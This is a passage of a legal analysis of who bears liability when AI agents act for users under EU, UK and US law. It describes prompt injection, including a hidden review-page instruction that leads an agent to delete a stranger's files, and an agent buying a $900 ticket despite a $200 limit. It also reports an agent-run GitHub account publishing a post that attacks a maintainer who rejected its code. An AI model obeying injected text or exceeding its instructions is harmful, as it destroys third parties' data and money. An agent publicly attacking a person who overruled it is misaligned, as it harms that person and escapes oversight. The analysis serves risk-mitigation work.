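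PPC Land reported that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned about OpenClaw and similar agents on 12 February, citing data breaches and account takeovers. According to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026), the authority called such agents a "Trojan horse" and urged people and companies not to use them on sensitive systems. This was a public statement to everyone, not a use of the formal GDPR power to warn a particular company about its plans.

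The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, issues guidelines, and can make binding decisions when authorities disagree about a case. According to the privacy association IAPP, the board's work programme for 2026 and 2027 includes templates for breach notices and impact assessments, as well as guidance on legitimate interest and children's data. IAPP does not list agents among the topics. For now, operators have to apply the board's general guidelines to tool servers by analogy.

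Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has given the most detailed guidance. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is a 71-page guide for organisations. It excludes domestic use, so some of it applies only loosely to a consumer service. In October the AEPD advised users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to check what information an agent has stored (Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026)).

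Ireland's Data Protection Commission has come closest to enforcement. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several technology companies planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but promised not to after the commission objected. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR and says it will take further action if necessary. The promises bind only the companies that made them, but the commission would probably respond similarly to any other operator that trains on its subscribers' messages. More cases may follow, as the commission expects agents to feature in more of its work, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).

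### Legal basis and purpose

A controller needs a legal basis, one of the GDPR's permitted grounds, for each use of personal data. For Maria's calendar, the company can rely on its contract with her. It has no contract with Ana, so it would probably rely on legitimate interests. It must then identify a clear interest, show that using Ana's data is necessary for it, and check that Ana's interests do not outweigh its own. Using Ana's availability to find a time when both sisters are free would probably pass this test, but keeping it to improve the product probably would not.

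Using health information requires a further justification, such as explicit consent. Maria cannot consent on her father's behalf, and her exemption for household activity does not cover the company. The Data Protection Commission warns that people who write to an agent's user probably do not know about the agent, and that connecting agents to health data creates significant risks. The easiest solution is for the company's software to leave out the reason for the visit. The company could also lose access to its model over a privacy violation, because Anthropic bans uses that break privacy law, such as sharing personal information without consent.

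The company must also state a specific purpose and collect only the data it needs. This is hard for a general-purpose agent because a purpose like "helping users with tasks" would cover almost anything. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO suggests defining the purpose at each stage of the processing and letting users choose which tools and databases the agent can reach. For Maria, the purpose at step 3 is to find a shared free hour, which doesn't require a diagnosis.

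The AEPD illustrates the same principle with a guest list. To find out whether an employee is invited to an event, an agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. Either works, but downloading the list exposes every other guest's invitation. Likewise, a scheduling tool should ask whether Ana is free on Tuesday at three instead of copying her calendar.

The company must tell Maria who receives her data, so adding a server to the approved list can mean updating the privacy notice and the company's internal record of processing. The company must also be able to find and delete her information in the agent's memory and logs if she asks. The AEPD does not think every agent requires a formal impact assessment, but one that reads email and health information for 2,000 people probably does.

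### Security and transfers abroad

The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. As a minimum, the AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2", which others adapted from browser security. Under this rule, an agent should not process uncontrolled outside content, access sensitive information and act automatically all at once. If it does two of these, the operator must prevent or control the third.

The example service combines all three when its agent receives a reply from an unknown server and can also read Maria's email and send messages without asking her. Under the rule, the company could require her approval before the agent sends anything, keep her email out of that task, or accept replies only from sources whose integrity it can guarantee, which takes more than a place on the approved list.

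Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires a further safeguard. Unless the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately, the company will usually need to sign standard contractual clauses with the recipient. It cannot do this if a subscriber has just entered the server's address and the company does not know who owns it. The company could argue that Maria sent the data herself, but its own software wrote and sent the request, and some of the information was about other people.

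An approved server can also change the address it communicates through, which can change the region where it processes data. PromptArmor found 50 connectors that had changed addresses. The company's contract with a server's owner should require notice of such changes.

### When personal data leaks

A controller must report a personal data breach to the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A processor must inform its controller without undue delay.

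The company's position therefore depends on whose breach it is. Suppose its translation server, a processor, discovers a leak one Friday and tells the company at 10:00 the next Tuesday. The company generally has until 10:00 on the Friday of that second week to notify the authority, even if it does not yet know how many subscribers the leak affects. It can send the remaining details later.

If Maria's scheduling service leaks its own records, the service itself must notify the authority. The GDPR does not require it to tell the example company, which might learn of the leak from the news while its software is still sending requests. OpenAI requires app developers to report breaches to OpenAI, but not to other companies whose agents use the same server. The example company should ask for prompt notice as a condition of approval.

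If the agent sends Maria's medical letters to the wrong server, the breach is the company's own, even if a prompt injection caused it. The 72-hour notification period starts when the company becomes aware of the disclosure.

The credentials behind these connections can leak. The security firm Censys found more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw open to the internet, many leaking unencrypted API keys, login tokens and other credentials, according to the law firm Freshfields. That figure counts exposed systems, not thefts, so the total loss is unclear. Anyone who found a working key could run up charges on its owner's account, and a login token could open the owner's email or files. People who installed OpenClaw themselves had to replace the credentials and deal with any misuse, usually with no operator to help them. If the example company exposed its subscribers' tokens in the same way, it would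 have to investigate, notify up to 2,000 people and answer for what happened to their accounts.

The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation. If the company wrongly sent the father's health information and the scheduling service then leaked it, he could claim the full amount from either business, unless that business proved it was in no way responsible. Whichever one paid could then recover a share from the other. The company would know whom to pursue if it had reviewed the server, but it may have to bear the whole claim itself if a subscriber typed in the address.

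## Letting agents buy, message and make agreements for users

A subscriber who lets an agent use a checkout page or an inbox also lets it make promises. American statutes written around 2000 make most of those promises binding, but they give much less guidance on who must keep a promise when the agent does something nobody asked for.

### Why a purchase by software can bind a person

Contract law is based on agreement between people, but online shops usually make sales without a person involved on their side. The main state law on this problem is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without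 a person reviewing each step. The example company's agent fits this definition whenever it buys something without asking the user.

Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. According to the official comments, the human intention that a contract needs "flows from the programing and use of the machine". So when a subscriber's agent orders ink from a shop's checkout software, the order is an ordinary sale.

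Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract similarly does not lose legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the Act doesn't explain what makes an action attributable. Section 9 of UETA gives some guidance by attributing a record to a person if the record was that person's act. The comments include in this the acts of the person's electronic agent, which they call a tool. But the section doesn't change the existing rules of attribution.

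Under E-SIGN's definition, as reproduced by OpenJurist, an electronic agent acts without human review "at the time of the action or response". A subscriber's general permission on Monday therefore does not count as review of Friday's purchase. If the subscriber approves the exact order on screen, a court hardly needs the rules on electronic agents, because the subscriber's own click accepts the deal.

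The comments to UETA attribute a machine's records to "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were usually the same business. In a connected service, the subscriber operates the agent and the company programs it, so the phrase fits both. A shop will normally treat the subscriber as the buyer, because the order carries the subscriber's name, account and card, and a court would probably do the same. That may change if the company orders through its own accounts, as Perplexity did with "Buy with Pro", because under ordinary agency law someone who buys for a person they do not name is usually liable on the contract. The example company should let its agent order only in the subscriber's name.

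### When the agent departs from its instructions

Suppose Daniel Reed, a subscriber in Ohio, wants 100 envelopes but ends up with an order for 1,000. His rights depend on who made the mistake.

If Daniel typed the extra zero himself on a shop's website, section 10 of UETA may let him cancel if the site gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error. He must also tell the shop promptly, return the envelopes as instructed and not have used them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

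If the agent added the zero, Daniel does not have that right, because the comments confine it to human error. They treat a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error" and leave it mostly to the general law of mistake. Under that law, a buyer whose mistake the seller did not share can usually get out of the contract only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing it would be unconscionable. A stationery shop has no reason to doubt an order for 1,000 envelopes. It can also argue that people who hand their shopping to software accept the risk of its errors.

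UETA has one more way to avoid an erroneous order, which could become useful for agents. If the two sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that side can avoid an order containing an error the procedure would have caught. A spending limit might qualify if it is sent with the order in a form the shop has promised to check, but it would not if it exists only in Daniel's chat with the agent.

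Daniel could make a bolder argument based on the statute's age. Its drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They also foresaw software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. A model that fails to follow a plain instruction is arguably no longer the kind of tool they meant. This argument is weak against an innocent shop, which could not see the instruction. If Daniel had sent a human assistant with a limit the shop didn't know about, he would normally be bound by whatever the assistant appeared to have authority to buy. He could then claim against the assistant, whereas with an AI agent his claim would be against the company.

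Daniel has a stronger case if a stranger hijacked the agent, because UETA lets a person rebut attribution with evidence of fraud or forgery. However, a valid login is good evidence for the shop, and in a prompt injection the order did come from Daniel's own agent. The two statutes have no rule on whether such an order is more like a forged signature or a careless employee's mistake.

### Emails and terms nobody read

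An agent can also make a contract by email. Suppose Daniel is selling a bicycle and asks the agent to find out what a buyer would pay. The buyer offers $350 and the agent replies, "Deal," so the buyer can reasonably believe that the bicycle is sold. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can show that agreement, and exchanging emails about the price probably does.

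The AI notice at the foot of the email, "Sent by an AI assistant for Daniel Reed," does not prevent this, because it identifies Daniel as the person making the promise. If Daniel wants the agent only to negotiate, the email should also include a sentence saying that no agreement is final until he confirms it. The company could insert that sentence by default.

Incoming mail is also a risk, because under section 15 a person receives a message when it enters the system they use for such messages, even if no individual knows it has arrived. If a landlord emails a notice with a deadline and the agent files it under "newsletters", Daniel has probably still received it.

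The same goes for terms that the agent accepts on a website. The comments to UETA describe a visitor who clicks "I agree" and is bound by the restrictions on the page. When an agent clicks, the subscriber may be bound by an automatic renewal or an arbitration clause that no human on either side read at the time. The company's software should at least ask the subscriber before the agent starts a subscription that renews.

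### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a chatbot that gave a customer wrong information. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

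Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found the airline responsible for the information the chatbot gave because the chatbot was part of its website. Moffatt should have paid C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded the C$650.88 that Moffatt had overpaid. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

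The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. It did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a contractual promise. Air Canada might have had a defence in its contract with passengers, but it never produced the relevant terms. It also offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The decision comes from a small-claims body in British Columbia and does not bind other courts.

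The tribunal's reasoning in the Air Canada case fits the example company best when the agent tells a subscriber something false, such as that a ticket is refundable. It fits less well when the agent buys the wrong ticket, because a purchase is not a statement that anyone relied on, and Air Canada's chatbot could only talk to customers. Only one business was behind that chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the company that built an agent or the person who gave it orders was responsible.

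Agents may also make such cases harder for customers to win. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A judge might expect an agent to do so, since it could have read both pages in a few seconds.

### What consumer regulators expect

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. The business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. It should test the agent before using it, have people check its work and fix problems quickly.

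Most of the examples concern a shop's own agents, such as one that handles refunds, but one concerns a service close to the example company, whose agent looks for the cheapest deals. Such a service has to disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. If the example company's agent reports "the cheapest ink" after checking three shops, it should also say that it checked three.

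The CMA (2026) published a statement specifically on personal agents on 24 November, the day Meta launched Muse in the UK. The regulator expects suppliers to explain an agent's risks at sign-up and during use, and to give people easy control over what it can access and do alone. The terms should match the marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta made its terms fairer after discussions with the CMA. A company would struggle to meet these expectations if it advertised an agent people can forget about but made subscribers responsible in the small print for checking everything the agent does.

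The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* gives the example of an agent that negotiates offers, switches providers and buys things for its user. According to the law firm Ashurst, the safeguards in that example include mandatory confirmation. Confirmation would also help the company show what the subscriber agreed to.

The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. The example company takes in $480,000 a year from 2,000 subscribers paying $20 a month, so its maximum fine would be £300,000. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had used its new powers to impose more than £11.8 million in fines and settle seven cases since April.

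The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's view that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. His remarks show how the agency may interpret existing law, though they are not a rule.

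Ferguson has been more lenient towards companies that only make tools. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented two years ago from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson objected to penalising a developer for the possibility that other people might misuse a general-purpose product. The two positions are compatible if the FTC treats making a tool differently from using one. A connected service does both, so its operator would struggle to argue that it only makes tools when its own software made the purchase.

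The clearest risk under American law is ordinary deceptive advertising. If a company advertises that its agent "never goes over your limit" but sets that limit only through a sentence in the model's instructions, the advertisement is probably deceptive.

### Who bears a mistaken card payment

Federal rules protect Americans against unauthorized payments. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

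| | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| When a payment is unauthorized | Someone else made it without actual authority, and the account holder got no benefit | Someone else made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit |
| Most the customer can lose | $50 after prompt notice of a lost or stolen card, up to $500 after late notice, and possibly more if the customer ignores a statement for 60 days | $50 |

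A subscriber who gave the agent the card will have trouble using either rule. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who lets someone else use a card is fully liable even if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. An Alabama appeals court reached a similar result for a charge card in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Martin had let a business associate charge up to $500, and the associate charged about $5,300. The court held that Martin had authorized the use, so the $50 limit did not protect him.

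Both rules were written with people in mind. A bank could treat the agent's purchase as the subscriber's own act or as the company's act with the subscriber's permission, and the payment is authorized either way. Other card disputes are little help because they mostly concern sellers who charge the wrong amount or fail to deliver, and here the seller delivered what the agent ordered.

OpenAI's terms for Dots, its personal agents, show how a provider can use this gap. They make users responsible for transactions and require them to give purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas' *GPT Must Comply With Usage Policies* dates the Dots responsibilities to a change on 30 September. When a user reports an error, the bank may reply that the payment was authorized. Under the terms, the user then bears the loss, unless consumer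 law or a claim against OpenAI shifts it.

Copying these disclaimers may not fully protect an operator. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz as warning that courts may scrutinize them when the company designed or controlled the agent. In the UK, a business cannot exclude its duty to provide a consumer service with reasonable care and skill.

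British card protections are uncertain too. Under Section 75, a credit-card company normally shares the seller's liability for purchases between £100 and £30,000. Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* reports that nobody yet knows whether this rule, or the card networks' own refund process, covers purchases made inside an AI platform. If an agent buys the wrong thing, British and EU shoppers can still return many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right does not cover flights.

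Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme for agent payments in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent. Visa's scheme also lets the cardholder set spending conditions. A stolen token is less useful to a thief than a card number, and the schemes' records make it easier to prove what the user allowed. The token does not determine who pays for a mistake, so an operator still has to read the network's dispute rules. Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. Banks have a financial interest in the issue because they pay for much card fraud.

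### A $900 ticket on a $200 limit

Daniel asks the agent to book a flight to Denver next month for up to $200. He has saved his credit card with the company. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $900, and Daniel notices two days later.

In one version, the model ignored the limit, and the company's code did not check the price. The airline displayed the price and refund terms correctly and did not know about the $200 limit, so it has a valid contract and keeps the $900. The card issuer will probably reject Daniel's dispute, because he gave the agent the card and the ticket is in his name.

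His remaining claim is against the company, for failing to follow his instructions or for carelessness. If he has no use for the ticket, he has lost $900. If he takes the flight and would otherwise have paid $200 for one, he has lost $700. The company's terms might limit its liability to a year's fees, or $240. If a court upholds the limit and Daniel does not fly, the company pays $240 and he loses the other $660. If the court rejects the limit, the company pays the full $900 and is unlikely to recover any of it from its model provider.

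In the other version, hidden text on a travel blog hijacks the agent, which buys the $900 ticket for a stranger. Daniel gets no benefit and never gave the stranger any authority, so he has a good argument that the payment was unauthorized and that he owes at most $50. The issuer may argue that his own agent made the purchase. If Daniel wins, the issuer will credit him at least $850 and try to recover the money from the airline under the card network's rules. The airline may still be able to cancel the ticket and resell the seat. Whoever is left with the loss could try to recover it from the company, whose liability to outsiders depends on tort law.

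| | The agent ignored the limit | A stranger hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | $660 if the company's liability limit is valid, otherwise nothing | At most $50 if the payment counts as unauthorized |
| Company | $240 or $900 | Nothing at first, but it may face a claim |
| Airline | Keeps the $900 | May have to return the money |
| Card issuer | Nothing | Bears what it cannot recover from the airline |

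If the issuer wins the argument over the hijacked agent, Daniel is back to claiming $900 from the company.

A prompt receipt might have saved the money in the first version. US rules require airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours if they book at least a week before departure, but Daniel found out a day too late. A card number with a $200 cap would have stopped both purchases at checkout.

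## Working out who pays when an agent harms someone else

Contracts between Daniel Reed, the airline and the bank settled part of the loss on his $900 ticket, but a stranger has no contract with anyone in the chain. Suppose Priya Shah, a photographer in Sacramento, is editing Daniel's wedding pictures and shares an online folder with him so he can pick his favourites. The folder also holds her records of other customers and some family photos. Daniel asks the example company's agent to find a good print shop. One review page contains a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to delete every file it can reach. The agent requests the deletion, and the company's software carries it out without asking anyone to confirm. Priya spends $10,000 rebuilding her records and loses $20,000 in bookings.

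Priya never accepted the company's terms, so they cannot limit what the company owes her. But she also cannot sue for breach of contract, so she needs a claim that doesn't require a contract.

### Negligence

Negligence is the tort of causing harm through carelessness. Priya must prove four things.

1. **Duty.** The defendant had to take care to avoid this kind of harm. California starts from a broad rule, which the California Legislature (2025) restated in an analysis of a bill on AI: people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.
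2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of result.
4. **Loss.** The claimant suffered damage that the law compensates.

Most of the argument would be about breach. Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

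Suppose a confirmation screen for deletions would cost the company $8,000 a year, including revenue lost from subscribers who leave because it annoys them. Without the screen, there is a 2% chance each year that a hijacked agent destroys $600,000 worth of other people's files. The expected loss is $12,000 a year, so if the screen would prevent nearly all of it, leaving it out is negligent. Paying staff to watch every session might cost $300,000 a year, and on these figures the law would not require it. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but the comparison shows why cheap controls on irreversible actions are so important.

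The company will argue that whoever wrote the hidden text caused the harm. A stranger's crime can break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm, but usually not when the act was careless because it risked that crime. A building manager who leaves the front door unlocked, for example, can be liable for a burglary. After David C's warning about prompt injection, a company that lets an agent read strangers' pages and delete files unattended is in much the same position.

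Loss may be the hardest element for Priya to prove. American courts often refuse compensation when a stranger's carelessness causes only financial harm, without injury or property damage. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) to local businesses that had lost income after a gas leak. Priya therefore has to argue that her files were property and that the agent destroyed them. *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003) gives her some support, since the Ninth Circuit accepted that an internet domain name could be property under California law, but courts disagree about whether data is property.

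She could also sue Daniel for giving an agent access to a folder of other people's files. His carelessness is less obvious, since he only asked for a print shop and the company's software controlled which of his accounts the agent could reach. A claim against the model provider would have to identify something careless in how it trained or supplied the model. The provider would answer that the company chose the tools and left out the confirmation step.

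### The defence that California removed

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by Assembly Bill 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The company therefore can't defend itself there by saying that it never told the agent to delete anything and that the model made the decision by itself. The rule also covers the model provider and probably Daniel.

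The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute does not make anyone liable, and Priya still has to prove her case. It leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a defendant may still offer evidence that other people were at fault.

| What the company might argue | Under section 1714.46 |
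|---|---|
| The model chose to delete the folder by itself | Barred |
| No reasonable company could have foreseen a deletion like this | Allowed, though weak for a prompt injection |
| Priya had already lost the files before the agent reached them | Allowed, because it concerns causation |
| The attacker and Daniel were also to blame | Allowed, and it may reduce the company's final share |

The second argument could restore part of the barred defence. A company might concede that autonomy is no excuse but argue that its agent behaved too strangely for anyone to predict. Courts will have to decide how precisely a defendant must foresee the harm. The statute has some effect if it is enough to foresee that a tricked agent might destroy files, but it bars little more than the wording of the defence if the claimant must show that the company could foresee the exact steps the agent took. The first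 reading fits ordinary negligence law better, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

The claimants in the California suit against OpenAI also rely on the statute.

### Product liability in the United States

A claimant in a product-liability case does not always have to prove carelessness. She must show that the defendant sold a product that was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused injury or damage to property other than the product itself. In a design case, many courts also expect her to show that a safer design was feasible, which makes the inquiry similar to one for negligence. Priya would propose a design with the missing confirmation screen.

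Priya's first difficulty is that these rules were developed for physical goods, and American courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. That reasoning applies more easily to an agent that deletes files than to a chatbot, because the complaint is about an action. Priya would still face the same dispute over whether lost data is damaged property, so a product-liability claim adds little to her negligence claim.

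### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law will soon treat software, including AI, as a product. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and it covers software delivered through the cloud, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The example company would therefore count as a manufacturer even though subscribers never install anything. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into a paid service can be liable for its defects.

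The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start a day later, but a correction changed it, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. A service launched earlier starts out under the old rules, but the directive's recitals treat software as newly supplied when an update substantially modifies it. If the company updates its existing agent in January 2027 so that it can delete files, the updated version probably falls under the new rules.

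A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Here the claimant's complaint is that the service let the model delete files without a check. The company might respond that nobody can expect complete protection from prompt injection, since no complete fix exists. That is a fair point about the model, but it does not address the missing check in the service.

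The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. Covington (2025) says a defect is also presumed when an "obvious malfunction" causes damage during reasonably foreseeable use. That presumption seems likely to cover an agent that deletes a photographer's files while looking for a print shop. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

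The directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable when a defect and a third party's act cause the damage together, so an attacker's involvement does not reduce what the company owes the victim. Many states keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product was released, but it would not help with prompt injection, which is already well known. The company stays responsible for security updates while it controls the software, and it cannot exclude or limit this liability in its terms.

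The types of damage covered are much narrower. They include death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. The old €500 deductible for property damage no longer applies. The directive does not cover money lost in a bad transaction. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer, and the directive would not change that.

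If Priya worked in Berlin, she could therefore claim for the family photos but not for her customer records or the lost bookings. She would need another legal basis to recover nearly all of the $30,000.

A directive also needs national laws before it can bind private companies, and many governments are late in passing them. Four days before the start date, the position was:

| Latest known position | Member states |
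|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Not finished in late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland, Romania |
| Proposed to start late, on 1 January 2027 | Sweden |
| Draft prepared by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia |
| First steps only by late summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

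The late-November entries come from Wolf Theiss and the late-summer ones from Reed Smith, so the status of some states in the last three rows may have changed since. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, with publication on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria had only a ministry's draft. The Swedish date comes from *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament, which planned to vote on 25 November.

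The old rules may continue for some time for the company's Irish subscribers and the people around them, although national courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can. Waiting for each parliament to act would be a poor plan. Bulgaria's draft, for example, would cover products supplied from 9 December even if it passes after that date. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app in Austria, advises software sellers to prepare as if the new law already applied.

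The EU has no separate liability law for AI. The Commission proposed one in 2022 and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk et al., 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing such rules back.

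### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. This liability for someone else's wrong is called vicarious liability. The claimant must show that the wrongdoer was an employee and committed a tort within the scope of the work.

An AI agent cannot meet the first two conditions, because it is not a person and cannot commit a tort. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy. It could hold the business liable if a human assistant would have been careless to do the same thing. Priya would have a strong case under that test, because an assistant who was looking for a print shop, read "delete every file you can reach" on a review page and obeyed would have been very careless.

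Employers are often liable when a con artist fools an employee at work, because the employee is still trying to do the job, though badly. The same reasoning would count against the company if it argued that a hijacked agent is no longer doing its job, because the agent read the page as part of Daniel's task and the company's own software performed the deletion.

It is harder to decide whether the company or Daniel should count as the employer. In the English case *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver injured someone. The stevedores told him what to move, but the authority still controlled how he worked the crane. The House of Lords held the authority liable, although the hire contract called the driver the stevedores' servant. Like the stevedores, Daniel chose the task, while the company controlled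 how the agent did it. By the same reasoning, a clause in the company's terms that makes subscribers responsible for the agent should not defeat a stranger's claim against the company.

### When the law requires intent

Some wrongs require a particular state of mind. In criminal law, these include theft, fraud and many offences under the CFAA. In tort law, conversion (taking or destroying someone's property as if it were one's own) requires a deliberate act, so carelessly losing the property is not enough.

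Nobody Priya can easily find had the necessary intent. Daniel wanted prints, and the company wanted its agent to find them. The model produced a request to delete files, but courts have no established way to treat a model's output as intent. Section 1714.46 stops a defendant from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it does not attribute intent to the defendant.

The law treats a person who deliberately uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime as having committed it, and the same should apply to an attacker who uses someone else's agent to destroy files. The company could also have a guilty state of mind through its own staff. If engineers learned in March that the agent was deleting outsiders' files and managers kept it running until June, a prosecutor could argue that the company was reckless, if recklessness is enough for the offence, and a civil claimant could ask for punitive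 damages.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) proposes judging AI agents by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies that use them to those standards. This works well for compensation, but it would be a troubling basis for criminal punishment because a person could go to prison for a crime that no human intended.

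### False statements about people

In American law, a person who sues for defamation must generally prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at least negligent about its truth, and caused harm. A public figure must go beyond negligence and prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A model has neither knowledge nor doubts in the legal sense, so a public figure suing over a model's statement needs evidence of what a person knew or doubted.

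A Munich court ruling, reported in June 2026, puts more responsibility on the company behind the software. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to subscription scams. The court found that the system had confused them with other companies (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). On 28 May, the court issued a preliminary injunction ordering Google to stop repeating the claims. It awarded no damages, and Google said it would appeal.

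German courts usually hold a search engine liable for someone else's page only after it learns of a clear violation. The Munich court instead treated AI Overviews as Google's own content and rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves (The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026)). According to Security Management (2026), the court also denied the summaries free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them.

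A Georgia judge had ruled the other way in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, and partly because the journalist did not believe it. Both points are much weaker defenses for an agent than for a chatbot. If the example company's agent mixed up two photographers and emailed Priya's customers that she was a fraud, the customers would have seen no warning about errors and might well believe the email.

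The clearest example of an agent attacking someone comes from open-source software. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun asked to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to Willison (2026), the account replied with a link to a blog post denouncing him. The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because AI agents were unwelcome. Willison concluded that an agent was running the account on OpenClaw.

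Shambaugh would have trouble winning a defamation claim over the passages that journalists quoted. "Gatekeeping" and "prejudice" are mostly opinions, and the post gave the facts behind them. He would have a much stronger claim if the post had made a false factual accusation, such as that he had taken a bribe.

- **The person who ran the agent** is the best candidate. Giving a program a public blog and letting it write about named people unreviewed is arguably careless. The difficulty would be finding that person behind the account.
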